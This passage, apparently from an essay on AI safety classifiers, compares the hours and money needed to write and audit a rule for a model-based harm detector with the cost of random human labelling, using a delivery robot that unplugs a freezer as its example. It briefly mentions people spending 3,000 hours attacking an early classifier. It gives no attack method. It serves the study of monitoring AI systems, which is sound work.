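| Audit 500 labels, two people | 8.3 h |
| Discuss the disagreements and revise the rule | 4 h |
| Audit 500 new labels, two people | 8.3 h |
| Total | 28.7 h |

The audit might include 200 deliveries that the model flagged, to measure false alarms; 200 invented deliveries that break the rule, to measure misses; and 100 ordinary deliveries. A random sample wouldn't work, because 500 random deliveries would probably contain no harm.

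The rule takes less than a hundredth of the time that random labelling takes, but it saves proportionally less money. If the people working on the rule earn $100 an hour and each model label costs 1 cent, the rule costs about $3,900. Random labelling by people earning $10 an hour costs about $33,000, between eight and nine times as much. Under these assumptions, the rule is cheaper only when the harm occurs in fewer than about one delivery in 1,200.

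Random labelling is also a weak baseline. If the developer can raise the harm rate to 1 in 100, by starting the robot near the danger or having a program screen the logs, labelling takes 33 hours and costs $333. It is then cheaper than the rule unless finding or staging the examples costs more than about $3,500. In the freezer case, the logs may contain no examples, and the developer wouldn't think to stage any until somebody had foreseen the harm.

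These figures leave out the final testing, which can take far more time than writing the rule. People spent 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's early classifier, nearly as many as the 3,333 hours of random labelling. Anthropic needed this testing because some users will try to defeat the classifier, whereas few people will try to trick a delivery robot into unplugging a freezer.
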